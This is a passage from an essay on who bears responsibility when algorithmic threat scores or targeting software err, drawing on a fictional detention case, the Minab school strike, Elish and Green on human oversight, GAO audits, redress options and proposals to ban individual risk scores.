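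A governor's security unit also has a conflict of interest, because it decides which of the governor's critics look dangerous. Before ordering an interview, the unit should have to give a reason for concern other than hostility to the governor's politics. Someone outside the governor's office should check a sample of those reasons.

### Who controlled what

In the first version of the fictional case, the governor's head of security ordered officers to detain Neil Garrity, an electrician, because of another man's posts. Five parties contributed to that order.

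| | What they controlled | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How the platform matched accounts, and what its summaries disclosed | Matching by name alone merges different people |
| Purchasing agency | The choice of platform, the threshold of 60, the records it connected and the number of staff | The platform never received the front desk's visitor log |
| Analyst | Whether to open the emails and check the accounts | The rifle posts came from a second man, if she had time to look |
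| Supervisor (the deputy who wrote the briefing) | The wording of the briefing, and whether to ask for a review | Nobody had reviewed the file |
| Official | The order to detain | The briefing gave no source for its main claim |

One party's responsibility for a mistake doesn't reduce another's. The head of security is answerable for ordering a detention without asking for the evidence, and the vendor is still answerable for merging two men's accounts.

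The analyst's share of the blame depends on her working conditions. If she had an hour for the file and didn't open the emails, she neglected her job. If the agency gave her four hours to review forty files, its managers had in effect decided that most files would get no real review.

The division of responsibility changes if the error is a missed attack. With the accounts correctly separated, Garrity scores 38 and no analyst sees his file. If he then attacked the governor, most of the responsibility would lie with the people who set the threshold and did not connect the visitor log.

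### How the nearest person absorbs the blame

Inquiries and newspapers sometimes divide responsibility differently. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure he or she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

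One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator tank, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running. Yet a presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident, and early headlines blamed human error.

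In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon said Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking was switched off in self-driving mode.

Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a machine that gave several patients massive overdoses of radiation in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, partly because the harm came to light slowly and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer. Elish expects operators to take the blame mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. Her cases are too few to show how often this happens, and they concern public opinion rather than legal liability.

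An attack on a public figure is sudden and highly visible, so an analyst who had cleared the attacker would be an obvious person to blame. A detailed audit trail could make this worse by showing that she spent six minutes on the file, while the decision to give her forty files might not be recorded. Records of how the agency chose its threshold and staffing therefore protect analysts as well as the public.

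### Can people do what oversight rules ask?

Green argues that many oversight rules create this problem. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and found two flaws in them.

First, people mostly can't do what the rules require. For example, London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. Agencies usually buy software because they expect it to predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Green considers spotting those mistakes harder than making the prediction unaided. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

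The second flaw is that the rules make bad tools look safe. An agency can praise the software when it works and blame the human reviewer when it fails. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief said that "what failed was a horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In Green's view, the leaders who chose such a system were more responsible than the detective.

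One reply is that people catch errors when review is well designed. Green himself cites an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's mistakes. He also accepts that it can help to judge a case before seeing the software's answer. Reviewers in the EU's airline passenger scheme rejected most automated matches. People also caught most wrong AI answers when they checked them against source passages.

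Reviewers in the passenger scheme and the source-checking experiment had something definite to check, such as an identity or a sentence in an article, and people can often find mistakes in such things. There is much less evidence that they can tell when a forecast of someone's future violence is wrong, and Green's criticism is most convincing for such forecasts.

Another reply is that people who rely on their own judgement also make serious mistakes, as they did on the USS Vincennes and at Butler. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and consistently than public servants. Dropping a tool may therefore just bring back older errors. But this is a reason to compare analysts' work with and without the tool rather than assume that the tool helps.

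Better review can't resolve Green's objection that, if a surveillance tool violates people's rights, catching its errors only makes it harder to oppose.

### The dispute over the Minab school strike

A military case shows how hard it can be to assign blame among data, users and software. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Death tolls differ, but a UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The US military was using Maven, a targeting platform made by the software company Palantir.

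Each account puts the main failure in a different place:

- **Old data.** A preliminary military inquiry found that officers had set the target using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, The New York Times (2026) reported. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring Iranian base.
- **A note that went unseen.** An analyst had flagged the change in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst's note was in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database.
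- **The users.** US officials said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale information. This comes from 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports.
- **The software.** EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

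Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that sources blamed people, not AI, for the strike, and that the compound was probably on a target list the military had built up over decades. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

These accounts are largely compatible. Maven could have recommended a site from an old list while its users wrongly assumed it had checked the list. Palantir may be right about its duties, but it is still unclear who should have told the users what Maven did not check.

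The Pentagon had not released the full findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Members of Congress had demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, officials planned to withhold them until after the November elections, and the US government had still not admitted responsibility (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*).

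### What outside auditors examined

The most recent public audit of protective work is GAO's September 2026 report on the Secret Service's protection policies. It shows how outside scrutiny works, although it does not examine AI, risk scores or how analysts assess individuals.

Two members of Congress requested the audit, which took about 15 months. GAO checked whether the Secret Service had followed its own rules. It found 83 security incidents in fiscal years 2015 to 2025, 25 of which led to policy changes. The other 58 may not have needed any change, and officials said some had revealed no weaknesses. But staff did not have to record their reasons for leaving a policy unchanged, so GAO sometimes couldn't determine them. The Secret Service could not find the form for an 84th incident. Eight of its 22 policies on planning visits were also overdue for review, including one from 2001.

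An audit like this depends on what the agency records. The Secret Service defines an incident as something that interrupts its protective work, such as a break-in, a suspicious vehicle or a blocked motorcade. Detaining a harmless man does not necessarily interrupt that work, so an auditor who started from the list of incidents might never learn of him. Auditors would also struggle to judge analysts' reviews of AI scores if the agency had no written rule on what a review must contain.

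GAO can recommend changes but can't order them. The Department of Homeland Security agreed that the Secret Service should record its reasons when an incident leads to no policy change. An agency could apply the same rule to threat files it closes without action. But agreement doesn't guarantee quick results. GAO made eight recommendations after its inquiry into Butler. By July 2026, a year later, the Secret Service had fully carried out three, partly addressed four and taken no steps on one.

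### What a wrongly assessed person can learn or challenge

Many people never find out that an agency has assessed them. The US Privacy Act of 1974 lets people see and correct many federal records about themselves, but agencies can exempt records kept to protect the president and others guarded by the Secret Service. In the EU and the UK, people can ask the police for the data held about them. If the police refuse, the data protection regulator can check the file on the person's behalf, but it may tell the person only that it has checked.

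What someone can challenge depends on what the agency did. If police arrest and charge a man, he gets a lawyer and can contest the evidence. If agents have him committed to a hospital, he can normally get a hearing, though it will mostly concern his health. If they only interview him or watch his accounts, he usually gets no hearing. Even in a criminal case, a court may never examine the score that started the investigation, because prosecutors may rely entirely on what agents found later.

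Green points out that a right to request human review puts the burden on the person the decision has already harmed. Many people don't know about the right or can't afford to use it, and a remedy can take a long time. The man in Detroit at least knew that the police had arrested him. He sued, and in 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to stop arresting people solely because of a facial recognition match.

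Agencies can correct some errors without revealing their methods. Agents could ask a man during an interview whether an account is his. If asked, Garrity could have denied writing the rifle posts, which would have prompted someone to check. An independent reviewer with security clearance could handle complaints, correct the file and notify everyone who had received the wrong score, even if the agency could not tell the person what it had found.

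### Proof, review or a ban

Green would require agencies to show, before using a tool, that it is accurate enough for the decision and that staff can oversee it. They would test it with lay people, then with practitioners, and monitor it afterwards. A protective agency could do part of this before signing a contract by planting errors in closed files and comparing how many its analysts catch with and without the platform.

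Attacks are too rare for any such test to establish that a score forecasts them. A strict rule might therefore allow software that sorts messages or finds records, but would probably exclude software that predicts whether a named person will attack. The proof would also no longer be valid whenever the supplier changed the model.

Green's second stage is public approval. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments must explain a proposed surveillance technology at an open meeting and get the council's consent. Green suggests that state and federal agencies publish their plans and answer public comments. This puts on record who chose the tool, which makes it harder for those people to blame an analyst later.

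Protective agencies would object that publishing details could help attackers. A legislative committee with security clearance could examine the test results in private, although the public would then have to trust the committee. Approval could also reassure people about a bad tool, as Green says human oversight does. Institutional review is therefore much more useful when the reviewers have test results than when they have only the vendor's claims.

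The third option is to ban scores for individuals. Green supports outright bans on tools that violate basic rights, however accurate they are. He also argues that when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm isn't trustworthy, people alone should make it. Predicting whether a particular person will attack a public figure currently fits that description. A ban would not depend on an overworked analyst noticing a mistake, and harmless people would not have scores that carry over from one file to the next.

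If software were banned from rating people, analysts would still have to decide which cases to handle first, and a colleague's handwritten "high concern" can be as lasting as a software score of 87. The ban would also be easy to evade if software could score all of a person's messages and list the results under their name. It would have to cover any combined rating of a named person, while still letting software sort individual messages for reading.

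A ban does not have to stop research. An agency could have software score closed cases, hide the scores from everyone handling live ones, and have outsiders compare the scores with what investigators had found. If the scores revealed something analysts had missed, lawmakers could reconsider the ban.
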